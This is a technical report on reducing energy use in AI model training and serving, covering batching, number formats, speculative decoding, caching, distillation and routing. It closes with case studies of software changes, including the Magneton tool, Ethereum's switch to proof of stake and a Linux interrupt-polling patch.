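Suppose a GPU works for 80 milliseconds at 400 watts and then waits for 20 milliseconds at 100 watts. It uses 34 joules. If it spreads the same work over the full 100 milliseconds at 280 watts, it uses 28 joules, or 18% less, and the run finishes at the same time. Slowing down saves energy because a lower clock speed allows a lower voltage. The slowdown helps here, unlike in the physics simulation at the beginning, because the chip would have been on for the full 100 milliseconds anyway.

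*Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (Chung, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents Perseus, a system that identifies which computations can run more slowly without delaying the whole training run. With training split into four stages on A100 GPUs, Perseus saved 13.2% of GPU energy on a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the run took 0.1% longer. Savings on the other four models ranged from 3.2% to 12.9%. With eight stages on A40 GPUs, which have a wider range of clock speeds, savings ranged from 15.7% to 28.5%.

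The saving of "up to 30%" in the study's summary comes from a simulation of larger models in which one group of GPUs runs 20% slower than the others, which can slow down to match it. Without a slow group, the simulated savings on A100s were 13% to 15% for the full GPT-3 and 4% to 10% for BLOOM. All these figures cover only the GPUs, so a 13% saving is about 7% to 9% of a data centre's total energy use.

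Perseus leaves the running time unchanged, so it can't reduce the energy the chips use for idle power throughout the run. *Kareus* also shortens the run by letting GPUs exchange data while they calculate. Wu, Chung and Chowdhury (2026) found that the best way to overlap the two depends on the clock speed, so Kareus chooses both together. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model spread over 16 A100s, one training step used 26,745 joules with standard software. Perseus reduced this by 7%. Kareus reduced it by 11% and made the step 10.5% faster. Across the ten configurations that fitted in memory, Kareus used 7% to 22% less energy than the standard software.

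In one of those configurations, training ran faster with the chip at a steady 1,350 megahertz than with it set to the maximum of 1,410. At the higher setting, the chip kept hitting its power limit and slowing down, and the fluctuation wasted energy. Finding the best schedule took 32 GPU-hours on average, which is negligible for a training run that takes thousands.

### Runs that nobody uses

The savings described so far apply to a single training run, but developers carry out many runs and release only a few of the results. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) published the most detailed accounts, which cover the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They measured GPU power and multiplied it by 2.09 to allow for other equipment and cooling.

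| Activity | GPU-hours, millions | Energy, GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 | 1.9 |
| Experiments, searches and failed runs | 6.85 | 8.3 |
| Generating training data | 4.87 (a different chip) | 2.0 |

Development took 82% of the GPU-hours, excluding data generation. Halving the energy of the final runs alone would have reduced the total by 8%, while halving the energy of development would have reduced it by 34%.

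The Olmo 3 paper contrasts its 82% with about 50% in the earlier OLMo accounts, but the two percentages have different denominators. In the earlier accounts, development used 459 megawatt-hours and final training used 913, so development was 50% of final training and a third of the total. By GPU-hours it was 41%. The increase in development's share was therefore steeper than a rise from 50% to 82%. It came mostly from the extra stages after basic training, each of which needs its own experiments. The pattern seems similar at large companies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite an analysis of financial disclosures in which final runs account for 10% to 23% of spending on research computation at three large companies.

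Most published figures leave out the computing used for preliminary work and for failed or discarded runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for its released model and states that this excludes discarded runs, retries and tests. The LinMix researchers give 34,000 GPU-hours for their reported experiments and 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

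The energy used per GPU-hour also varies. Basic training of the larger Olmo 3 model used 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour, counting the whole data centre, while the later training of its instruction-following version used 0.79. Part of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which some GPUs generate practice answers and others adjust the model based on the quality of those answers. For the version that reasons at length, the GPUs that adjusted the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for answers. Starting a new answer as soon as one finished, instead of waiting for the longest in the batch, avoided an estimated 54% waste in generating answers.

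Stopping bad runs early reduces the energy used on runs that will be discarded. By default, Zeus stops a run once its cost reaches twice that of the best run so far. Repeated runs with identical settings usually differ by less than 14%, so a run that has already reached double is very unlikely to turn out best.

Developers can also experiment on small models. To compare mixtures of data, the LinMix researchers trained 3,072 models with 30 million parameters each. This took about 700 GPU-hours in total, as much as three training runs of their 1-billion-parameter target model. But small models can give the wrong answer. If the largest gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a developer who relies on small models could discard an important improvement because it may have little effect at that size.

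## Experiments on running AI models

Operators can reduce the energy a trained model uses per response without retraining it, for instance by changing the batch size, the number format or the serving software. Chung and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, running 46 models on seven tasks in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips. They followed the ML.ENERGY method described earlier, so their figures for language models cover only the energy used by the GPUs of a busy server.

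### Batch size

Larger batches, which gave the three- to fivefold saving mentioned earlier, have diminishing returns. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on one B200 gained little beyond a batch of about 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model spread over eight B200s, was still gaining at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

Batching saves far more energy when the comparison starts from a single request. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured 11 models on H100 and closely related H200 GPUs in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*. Qwen3-8B used 3.10 joules per token when processing one request at a time and 0.081 in a batch of 64. This 38-fold reduction is close to the 42-fold reduction calculated earlier for a model of that size. Among the models tested at both batch sizes, ordinary ("dense") models used 24 to 41 times less energy per token in a batch of 64, and mixture-of-experts models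 used 8 to 13 times less. Chung and colleagues' range is probably narrower because their tests started from larger batches, where most of the saving has already happened.

Increasing the batch from one request to 32 lengthened the time between a user's tokens by only 9% to 34% on dense models. On mixture-of-experts models, it made that time 2.5 to 4 times as long, because each extra request activates experts that the others did not use.

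Adding GPUs reduces energy per token only if it allows a larger batch. At the same batch size, adding B200s always increased energy per token in Chung and colleagues' tests, because the GPUs spend time exchanging data and each has less to do. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B nearly fills the memory of one H100, which limits the batch to 64 requests. Two H100s could handle 2,048 requests at once, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%.

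### Long answers

Models that reason before answering use much more energy per response. Across all the models on B200s, Chung and colleagues measured an average of 184 joules for a reply in ordinary conversation and 4,625 joules, about 25 times as much, for a graduate-level science question with reasoning turned on. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the questions also differed and some of the science questions would need long answers anyway.

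The earlier Qwen 3 32B example compares the same two tasks on one B200. The science answers used 23 times as much energy as the conversation replies because they were 11.2 times as long and each token used 2.1 times as much energy. The higher energy per token has two causes. Long answers take up more memory, so the chip could handle only 128 science questions at once, compared with 512 conversations. Reducing the conversation batch to 128 raised its energy use from 0.151 to 0.209 joules per token, a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.5, from 0.209 to 0.312, comes from the extra context the chip has to read for every token.

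Cutting unnecessary tokens saves energy by shortening the answer and by leaving room for more requests. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 studies, describes a system that tests code while the model is still writing it and stops the model once the code passes. The system saved up to 89% of the energy, but it works only for tasks where a program can check that the answer is complete.

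### Mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts models use much less energy per token than dense models of the same total size. Chung and colleagues compared a Qwen model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token with the dense 32-billion-parameter version. The first used 3.56 times less energy per token on problem solving, a smaller reduction than the roughly tenfold drop in arithmetic. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model uses only 22 billion parameters per token, but it used more energy than the dense 32-billion model because its total size requires more GPUs.

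The energy advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as batches grow, as the theory predicts. Google's Gemma 4 family includes a dense model with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion, of which it uses about 4 billion per token. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the dense model used 6.5 times as much energy per token as the mixture-of-experts model for a single request, and 3.5 times as much in a batch of 64.

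A mixture-of-experts model uses more energy than a dense model with the same number of *active* parameters. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* that OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, needed up to 54% more energy than the dense OLMo 1B. The code for OLMoE's expert layers was 20% slower than ordinary matrix multiplication for one request and 63% slower for eight. OLMoE still used substantially less energy than the dense 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The most useful comparison would be with a dense model of equal quality, which would probably have between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

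The energy use of mixture-of-experts models also depends heavily on how the software launches work. The GPU processes each token as many small operations, and it can sit idle while the CPU launches them one by one. CUDA graphs, an NVIDIA feature, record the sequence once and replay it as a unit. In Ma and colleagues' tests, turning on CUDA graphs for a single request to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B cut the energy from 6.13 to 1.55 joules per token. For the dense Qwen3-14B, whose operations are larger, the energy fell only from 5.73 to 5.64 joules per token.

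### Fewer bits

The finding by Chung and colleagues that 8-bit numbers do worst in small batches comes from comparing 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models:

| Batch size | 8 bits used less energy | Median change in energy | 8 bits was faster | Median change in time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | +30% | 1 of 7 | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | 11 of 13 | −12% |
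| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | 11 of 12 | −11% |

The 8-bit version requires extra conversion work, and small batches give the chip too little to do to benefit from its faster 8-bit arithmetic. The middle row shows that speed is an unreliable guide to energy use. The 8-bit version was faster in most of those comparisons but saved energy in fewer than half, so it must sometimes have drawn more power.

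In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) got a much worse result for 8-bit numbers. They ran seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on an H100. During decode, the 8-bit versions often used two to three times as much energy as the 32-bit ones, while the 4-bit versions used about the same as the 32-bit ones. The researchers attribute this to the GPU spending much of its time waiting for the next operation while drawing about 120 watts, and to number conversion adding more small operations to wait for. During prefill, long prompts keep the chip busy, so switching larger models from 32 bits to a smaller format cut energy use by up to a factor of four.

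This is evidence against one way of running 8-bit models, not against 8-bit numbers in general. The researchers used a quantization library called bitsandbytes with Hugging Face's general-purpose Transformers library, not a specialised serving program. Ali and colleagues list better results from other software: a 4-bit method that used 2 to 2.5 times less energy per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, and a Raspberry Pi test in which 3- and 4-bit models used up to 79% less energy per token than 16-bit ones. The Raspberry Pi models also lost accuracy, so part of that saving came from accepting worse output.

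### Images and video

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in repeated steps. The number of steps can affect energy use more than the number of parameters. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it took 50 steps by default, compared with 28 for Stable Diffusion. Chung and colleagues measured 26,000 to 1.16 million joules (about 7 to 322 watt-hours) per video. Users can often save energy by reducing the number of steps, the resolution or the video length, though this usually lowers quality somewhat.

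Models that read images can also waste energy when the GPU has to wait for the CPU to prepare each picture. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this delay kept batches small and left GPU memory unused. A faster GPU would have spent even more of its time waiting, so improving the preparation code was more likely to save energy.

### How strong the published evidence is

Research on energy-saving techniques for language models is plentiful but badly documented. Of the 123 studies that Ali and colleagues reviewed, 63 do not name the tool that measured the energy, and only six used an external power meter. The review excluded no studies for weak methods, but it did exclude benchmark studies that neither proposed nor evaluated an energy-saving technique, so many of the remaining papers are by people testing their own techniques. The reported savings are therefore better evidence that a technique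 can work than of how much a typical operator would save.

### Continuous batching

The simplest way to form a batch is to collect some requests, run them together and wait for all of them to finish. If four answers need 10, 20, 30 and 100 tokens, the batch runs for 100 steps and has room for 400 tokens, but produces only 160. This method may also pad short prompts to the length of the longest, and the model then processes the padding as if it were text.

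With continuous batching, the server checks for finished answers after every step. When the 10-token answer is complete, the server gives its place to the next request in the queue and continues generating the other three. The batch stays nearly full as long as requests are waiting.

Published energy savings range from almost nothing to 42-fold, mostly because the baselines differ. Fernandez and colleagues compared continuous batching with batches that were already well filled. They found savings of up to 5% at large batch sizes, but the extra scheduling work outweighed the benefit at small ones. Their requests also had similar lengths, which left little waste to remove. A study in Ali and colleagues' review reported the 42-fold saving, but generation took 3.6 times as long. A saving that large probably includes the whole benefit of batching over answering one request at a time.

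### Testing the 100-fold saving

Delavande and colleagues report the largest saving from serving software. They ran Llama 3.1 8B in three ways:

| Set-up | Watt-hours per request | Joules per request |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers library, one request at a time | 0.12 | 432 |
| Text Generation Inference, with continuous batching | 0.0096 | 35 |
| The same, with a request exactly every 0.5 seconds | 0.0011 | 4 |

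Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's serving program, gives a 12.5-fold saving on these figures, and regular timing raises that to more than 100-fold.

One passage describes the 432-joule baseline as using 16-bit numbers, and another as using 32-bit numbers. If it used 32-bit numbers, some of the saving comes from the number format rather than from serving or timing.

The bigger problem is the 4 joules. Over a long run, the energy per request is the average power multiplied by the average time between requests. It doesn't matter how many requests overlap, because the chip's total energy and the number of requests stay the same. The paper puts the GPU's idle power at around 120 watts, so half a second between requests uses at least

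*120 watts × 0.5 seconds = 60 joules per request*

That is 15 times the reported figure. At that spacing, the experiment's 10,000 requests would take 5,000 seconds. If each request used 4 joules, the H100 would have drawn an average of 8 watts.

Delavande and colleagues do not explain how they counted idle time or divided energy between simultaneous requests. They may have left out the gaps between requests, but that alone would not explain the difference. Their prompts averaged about 1,200 tokens, and just processing a prompt of that length takes about 13 joules, according to the earlier estimate for a chip at peak speed. They may also have divided the energy of overlapping requests more than once.

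Counting idle power, requests sent every half second each use at least a seventh of the baseline energy, and more than the 35 joules measured without regular timing. The 12.5-fold saving is believable because batching alone can save that much, but the 100-fold saving is not. Ali and colleagues repeat the 100-fold figure without checking it.

In principle, an operator could still save energy by holding requests back briefly, processing them together, and then giving the chip other work or switching it off. Spreading requests evenly over time does not reduce the idle power of a chip that stays on.

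### Savings on recorded workloads

Fernandez and colleagues tested a more realistic mix of requests. They took prompt and answer lengths from three records of real use and estimated the energy needed to process all the requests on an A6000 workstation GPU, with batches as large as memory allowed. The baseline was plain PyTorch, the standard library for AI research. The improved version used the serving program vLLM with CUDA graphs.

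| Workload | Average prompt, tokens | Average answer, tokens | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations (BurstGPT) | 257 | 35 | 73% |
| Long conversations (Azure) | 1,632 | 106 | 72% |
| Code completion (Azure) | 2,511 | 23 | 38% |

Code completion probably gained least because it consists almost entirely of reading prompts, which keeps a chip fairly busy even in plain PyTorch.

These savings are measured against software that few large services would use, and a company that already runs vLLM has most of them. The researchers also assumed that every request was available from the start, so the server could always fill its batches, which a live service can't do at quiet times. Even so, the improved version used 27% to 64% more energy than their theoretical ideal, in which the chip does only the necessary arithmetic, at full speed. Reaching that ideal would save a further 21%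 to 39%.

Several techniques worked poorly under some conditions. Splitting Llama 3.1 8B over two GPUs cut the response time by 40% but raised energy use by 29%. Using four GPUs cut the response time by 61% but raised energy use by 55%. Ali and colleagues' review lists these cuts in response time next to the 73% energy saving, as if one system achieved both. PyTorch's compiler gave a 30% improvement on an A100 but only 2% on the slower A6000, where launching operations takes up less of the total time.

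### Context caching

A chat program usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn, and without caching the model processes all of it each time. With context caching, also called prefix caching, the server keeps the intermediate results from the previous turn. When a new request arrives, the server finds the longest stretch at the start of the request that matches something it has stored, loads those results and processes only the new tokens. In a short three-turn conversation given as an example in *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), the model processes 20 tokens without caching and 8 with it.

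*An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) points out that a single token that differs from the cached text prevents reuse. A programmer who puts the current time at the top of every prompt therefore loses the benefit of caching, and can keep nearly all of it by moving the time to the end.

*PrefixBench-H100* (2026) reports direct energy measurements for 40 requests, sent one after another, that shared an opening of 8,192 tokens. With NVIDIA's serving program TensorRT-LLM, caching the opening cut the energy from 496 to 399 joules per request, or 20%. With vLLM, the saving was up to 31%. Caching avoided nearly all the work of processing the prompts, but the model still had to generate every answer, so the total time with TensorRT-LLM fell by only 12%. Caching should save more on tasks with long prompts and very short answers.

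*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) reports that caching sped up reasoning models with 14 billion or more parameters but slowed down 7-billion-parameter ones, which need little computation to reread the prompt. Cached results also take up GPU memory that could hold a larger batch, so many operators move them to ordinary memory or disks.

Caching is well understood, but few researchers have directly measured its effect on energy use. Existing systems probably achieve much of the possible saving already. *SARP* (2026) cites an analysis of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in which 95.7% of input tokens were already in the cache.

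### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding tries to get several tokens from each reading of the model's weights:

1. A small, fast "drafter" guesses the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model checks all five in a single pass, which is possible because it can process known tokens together, as it does with a prompt.
3. It accepts the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with. Suppose the first three are right.
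4. It adds its own choice for the next token, so one pass has produced four tokens.

The large model still determines every token, so the quality of the answer should not change. Rejected guesses waste energy, however, because the large model has to check them too.

Ma and colleagues tested five kinds of drafter. For a single request, the best one for each model saved 15% to 77% of decode energy, with a median of 54%. In a batch of 64, the best one saved 15% to 52%. These figures overstate the technique's benefit because the best drafter was chosen after testing, and several others increased energy use at that batch size. Checking wrong guesses adds almost no overhead when there are few requests, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle, but it takes time from useful work when there are many. Fernandez and colleagues found the same pattern, with savings of up to 29% at small batch sizes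 but a 26% increase in energy use at a batch size of 128.

The energy saved also depends on the type of text. A drafter for Qwen's coding model had 5.9 tokens accepted per check on code but 2 to 3 on conversation. In a batch of 64, it cut energy use by 51% on code but increased it on conversation.

Generating output faster doesn't necessarily save energy. In *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies*, Dutta, Koley and colleagues (2026) ran single requests on eight models. The best combination cut energy use by a factor of 2.5, but on maths problems, one drafter made the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model 1.28 times as fast while using 19% more energy. The researchers measured energy with CodeCarbon, whose errors can be as large as that increase, but they saw increases in many combinations.

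The baseline can also exaggerate the benefit. Speculative decoding appeared to save 47% on the mixture-of-experts model JoyAI-LLM-Flash without CUDA graphs, but it saved 18% with them. Much of the apparent saving came from launching fewer operations, and CUDA graphs already reduce the overhead of launching them.

Speculative decoding is most useful when users need fast answers because, unlike batching, it speeds up each user's text. Ma and colleagues tested 11 models with a limit of 25 milliseconds per token. For 10 of them, the most efficient set-up with a drafter used 18% to 69% less energy than the most efficient one without. The other, Gemma's 31-billion-parameter model, could not meet the limit without a drafter. The evidence for speculative decoding is some of the best for any of these techniques, because independent groups have found both savings and losses and agree on where the losses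 begin.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The developer runs the teacher on many prompts and records its answers or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, then trains the student to reproduce them. The probabilities are useful because they also show which other tokens the teacher rated as likely. Users' requests then go to the student.

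Smaller models use less energy per token. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that energy use on an A100 GPU rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B used 3.2 times as much energy per token as Qwen3-4B for a single request and 2.6 times as much in a batch of 64.

That does not establish how much distillation saves for the same quality of service, because a student model may make more mistakes or write longer answers than its teacher. Ali and colleagues' review covers quantization, pruning and many other techniques but has no category for distillation, so the evidence for distillation's savings is mostly indirect.

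Generating training text with the teacher also uses energy once, up front. Suppose a 14-billion-parameter teacher generates 10 billion tokens at 0.136 joules each, the figure for Qwen3-14B in a batch of 64. That takes 378 kWh, not counting the energy to train the student. If the student uses 0.052 joules per token, like Qwen3-4B, running it instead of the teacher saves that much energy after about 16 billion tokens, or 23 million answers of 700 tokens. A popular service would produce that many answers quickly, but a company's internal tool might never do so.

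### Routing to smaller models

Operators can also keep both models and use the large one only when necessary. In one version, a program estimates the difficulty of each request and picks a model before either starts answering. In another, called a cascade, the small model answers first, and the system passes the request to the large one if the small model's confidence in its answer is too low.

If the small model uses 20 joules per answer and the large one 100, a cascade that sends 30% of requests on to the large model uses an average of 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 joules per request, half as much as always using the large model. If it sends on 90%, it uses 110 joules, more than the large model alone. The cascade saves energy only if it sends on fewer than 80% of requests.

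Ali and colleagues list many routing systems with large savings. GreenServ used 31% less energy and improved accuracy by 22%. Another system saved 67.5% but kept only 93.6% of the response quality. A cascade called HybridServe used up to 19.8 times less energy than earlier serving systems, but its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.8%.

The evidence that routing saves energy is convincing because small models use so much less than large ones. The size of the saving depends on how many requests are easy and on what routing is compared with. Comparing it with always using the largest model makes the saving look larger. Splitting requests between two models also adds to energy use, because both must stay loaded and draw power while idle, and each gets fewer requests to fill its batches. Studies that add up the energy of separate answers can miss this extra use.

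### Why the savings do not multiply

Multiplying these savings together would give enormous totals, but many of the techniques reduce the same waste. Batching and speculative decoding, for example, both spread each reading of the model's weights over more tokens. For Qwen3-8B, Ma and colleagues measured:

| Set-up | Joules per token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 3.10 | – |
| One request with speculative decoding | 1.23 | 2.5-fold |
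| Batch of 64 | 0.081 | 38-fold |
| Batch of 64 with speculative decoding | 0.063 | 49-fold |

Multiplying 2.5 by 38 would give about 96, nearly twice the measured 49.

A rough calculation explains most of the gap. If each token uses a share of the energy needed to read the weights, plus a fixed amount that neither technique reduces, the two measurements without speculation imply about 3.07 joules for the weights and 0.033 joules for the fixed part. A batch of 64 reduces the weights' share to 0.048 joules per token. Speculation can cut that to about 0.019, but the fixed 0.033 remains, so the total is 0.052 joules, a 60-fold reduction. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from checking wrong guesses, which uses more energy in a large batch.

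One technique can also remove the conditions another needs to save energy. Long reasoning fills the memory needed for large batches, and without large batches, 8-bit numbers may increase energy use. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, lowering an H200's clock speed to 1,500 megahertz saved 4% to 11% of energy without speculative decoding. With speculative decoding and batches of 16 or more, lowering the clock speed saved nothing, because the extra arithmetic had already pushed the chip to its power limit and slowed it to about 1,500 megahertz.

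Some published savings also overlap. Fernandez and colleagues' 73% saving and Delavande and colleagues' 12.5-fold reduction both include the benefit of better batching, so multiplying them would count that benefit twice. The only reliable way to find the combined saving is to measure the whole system before and after the changes, as Google did when it reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median Gemini prompt over one year.

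## Case reports of single software changes

Engineers sometimes report the effect of changing one thing in software that people already use, rather than in test programs. Many of these reports give the time, processor use or capacity saved, but not the energy.

### Finding waste by comparing programs that do the same job

*Magneton* (Pan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) looks for wasted energy by comparing AI software that does the same job. For example, vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers library can all run the same language model, and PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all provide the same basic operations. If two programs produce the same result in the same time, any extra energy that one of them uses is avoidable.

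Their tool, Magneton, works in four steps:

1. It runs both programs on the same model and input, recording every operation along with the data going in and out.
2. It matches groups of operations that turn equivalent inputs into equivalent outputs. The two programs may store the same numbers in a different order, so the tool compares properties of the data that don't depend on the order.
3. It flags a matched group if the energy differs by more than 10% and the cheaper version is no more than 1% slower or less accurate.
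4. It traces both programs back from the code running on the GPU to the point where they took different paths, which is often a function call or a setting.

Many operations are too short for the GPU's power sensor to measure accurately, so Magneton runs each one repeatedly. On five operations, this gave power figures within 4.1% of the reference values, while ordinary sensor readings were 50% to 81% too low.

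In the experiments on programming languages, energy use mostly rose with running time. But some of the faults that Pan and colleagues describe waste energy without slowing the program, so a programmer looking for slow code would miss them.

One such fault is in PyTorch's software for training a model on several GPUs. Each GPU works on its own share of the data, and the GPUs exchange results after every step. If one GPU runs out of data early, a feature called Join makes it keep sending zeros so that the others can complete their exchanges, so the finished GPU never idles. Pan and colleagues trained a small model on two H200 GPUs whose shares of the data differed by 33%, then changed the software so that the finished GPU could leave the group. Training time and accuracy stayed the same, and they report that total energy fell by about 23%.

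The 23% saving looks too high for two GPUs. If both draw the same power and one finishes with a third of the run left, switching it off completely at that point would save only a sixth of their combined energy, or 17%. The higher figure is possible only if sending zeros takes much more power than training, or if it covers just the GPU that finished early. The paper's table of results gives 7.0% for the same fault, which is easier to believe.

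Another fault came from an optimisation that increased energy use. A layer in Hugging Face's Transformers library multiplies two matrices and adds a third set of numbers in a single "fused" operation. Fusing usually saves energy because the chip doesn't have to write out the intermediate result and read it back. But for large 16-bit matrices, NVIDIA's library ran the fused version with a less efficient multiplication routine that read more from memory. On a one-layer version of GPT-2, the fused operation used 10% more energy than the two separate ones and took the same time. Pan and colleagues suspect that arithmetic limited the speed, so the extra memory traffic used energy without causing a delay. NVIDIA's library may select a different routine on another GPU, so this result needs checking on each type of chip.

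A default setting raised the energy use of the image generator Stable Diffusion by 12.5% and made it slower. NVIDIA's GPUs can multiply 32-bit numbers faster by first rounding them to a format called TF32. PyTorch used to do this automatically, but turned it off for matrix multiplication in version 1.12 because some users needed the precision. Image generation doesn't need that precision, but Stable Diffusion's default configuration left TF32 off.

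### Fifteen faults, not sixteen

Pan and colleagues tested Magneton on 16 known faults. The tool diagnosed 15 of them, the number given in the paper's results and conclusion, but the abstract incorrectly gives 16. It missed a PyTorch setting that kept the CPU busy while it waited. Magneton measures GPU operations, and this fault changed the energy use by less than 1%.

Fixing the 15 diagnosed faults saved 13.6% of energy on average, with a median of 7.7% and a range of 1.4% to 58.8%. Most of these figures are for a whole model or program running a task that triggers the fault, so users whose tasks don't trigger it might save nothing.

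The tool also found eight new faults. Developers have confirmed seven, and one fix is already part of the Transformers library. The fix stops the library from processing unneeded tokens, which saved 8.7% in the researchers' test. In another case, Transformers used five separate GPU routines to compute GELU, a function that GPT-2 applies in every layer, where vLLM used one. The single routine cut the function's energy use by 77%, but the whole model's by only 14% to 17%.

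Researchers find larger gaps when they compare entire programs. When both ran Llama 3 8B on the same requests, Transformers used up to 2.97 times as much energy as SGLang. No single fault explains this gap, so changing one line would not close it. A hobbyist who switched from Transformers to SGLang might save two-thirds of the GPU's energy, but a large company probably already uses specialised serving software.

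### Ethereum's change of method

The largest percentage energy saving from any well-known software change came from Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central operator. The computers need a way to decide who adds the next block of transactions. Simple voting would fail because one person could pose as thousands of voters.

Ethereum originally used proof of work, in which computers called miners raced to solve a puzzle by trying numbers at random. The winner added the next block and collected a reward. The software made the puzzle harder as miners added hardware, so blocks kept arriving at about the same rate. Extra mining therefore used more electricity without processing more transactions.

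Under proof of stake, participants lock up some of their own currency as collateral instead. The software picks one of them to add each block. *DeFi Lending During The Merge* (2023) explains that the chance of being picked is proportional to the amount locked up. An attacker would have to buy large amounts of currency rather than hardware. Participants still run computers to check transactions, but they no longer race each other. Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, in an upgrade called the Merge, after years of development and repeated delays.

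*An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake* (2022) uses estimates from the website Digiconomist, which put Ethereum's electricity use at an annual rate of 94 terawatt-hours at its peak in August 2022 and 0.015 terawatt-hours after the switch, a fall of 99.98%. The peak rate is equivalent to more than a fifth of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2024. *Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping* (2026) cites a more recent figure from Cambridge University of about 0.008 terawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant draw of 0.9 megawatts for the whole network.

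All of these are estimates, because nobody could meter thousands of privately owned machines. For the years of mining, Digiconomist starts from miners' income and assumes they spend a certain share of it on electricity. The result depends heavily on that share and on the price they pay for power.

To estimate the network's power use since the switch, researchers multiply the number of computers in it by a typical wattage. The computers range from tiny boards to large cloud servers, so the estimate depends heavily on the wattage chosen. *The energy consumption of Proof-of-Stake systems* (2023) estimates 33 to 963 kilowatts. *Electricity Consumption of Ethereum and Filecoin* (2024) reports that Digiconomist's average for the new system was nearly twice the paper's own, and that the difference can't be explained because Digiconomist hasn't published its method.

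These uncertainties hardly affect the conclusion. Even if the estimate of 94 terawatt-hours was four times too high and Cambridge's figure is ten times too low, Ethereum's electricity use would still have fallen by 99.7%.

The effect on the world's electricity use was smaller, because some miners took their machines elsewhere. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) traced at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power to other cryptocurrencies months later, including offshoots of Ethereum that kept proof of work. These miners continued even though mining had become 88% less profitable. If they used 12% of the electricity that Ethereum mining once did, that would be about 11 terawatt-hours a year, more than a thousand times what Ethereum now uses. The true amount could be lower, since the miners who stayed in business probably had the most efficient machines. Some of the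 other hardware may also still be using electricity under new owners, such as graphics cards resold for gaming.

Ethereum's switch away from proof of work cut its own energy use by well over 99%, but mining with the same hardware fell by at most 88% in the months that followed. Savings this large were possible because proof of work was designed to require a lot of computation to keep attackers out. Ordinary programs have no such deliberate computation to remove, so Ethereum is a poor guide to how much energy a programmer could save by improving a web server's code.

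### Thirty lines in Linux

In January 2025, the University of Waterloo's Cheriton School of Computer Science (2025) announced that a change of about 30 lines to Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, could cut energy use in data centres by as much as 30%.

The change concerns how a server detects data arriving from the network. The network card can interrupt the processor, which pauses its task to handle the new data. Interruptions use little energy when traffic is light, because the processor can sleep between them. When traffic is heavy, they repeatedly pause the program and push its data out of the cache. The alternative is polling, in which the program repeatedly checks for new data. Polling works well when data is always waiting, but a program that polls constantly keeps its processor cores fully busy even when nothing arrives.

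Linux already mixed the two methods, but it used a single timer for two purposes. Corbet (2025) explains in *Smarter IRQ suspension in the networking stack* that this timer set both how long to wait before turning interrupts back on after a quiet period and how long to wait for a busy program to return for more data. The wait should be short when a server is quiet and longer when it is busy. The new code adds a second, longer timer that applies only while data keeps arriving, so interrupts stay off during busy periods and return soon after a check finds no data.

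The idea came from Cai and Karsten (2023), in *Kernel vs. User-Level Networking*. On a server running memcached, a program that keeps frequently requested data in memory, their early version handled about 30% more requests per second when it used one of the machine's two processors, and about 45% more when it used both. Each request took almost the same number of instructions, but the processor executed them faster because it spent less time waiting.

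Joe Damato, an engineer at the internet company Fastly, worked with Karsten to turn the idea into code that Linux could adopt. Damato (2024), in *Suspend IRQs during application busy periods*, gives test results for memcached at different loads. The table shows how busy the processor was with the new mode's shorter timer set to 20 microseconds:

| Requests per second | Default Linux | Constant polling | New mode |
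|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 25% | 100% | 29% |
| 400,000 | 39% | 100% | 49% |
| 600,000 | 61% | 100% | 64% |
| 800,000 | 84% | 100% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% (handled only 920,000) | 100% | 88% |

How much processor time the new mode saves, if any, depends on the load and the mode it replaces. Compared with constant polling, it saves most when traffic is light. Compared with default Linux, it used slightly more processor time at light loads and less only at 800,000 requests per second and above. It did respond faster than the default at light loads. At 200,000 requests per second, the slowest 1% of responses took at least 170 microseconds instead of 458. Setting the timer to 200 microseconds reduced processor use at that load to 20%, below the default, but increased the average response time to 168 microseconds instead of 127.

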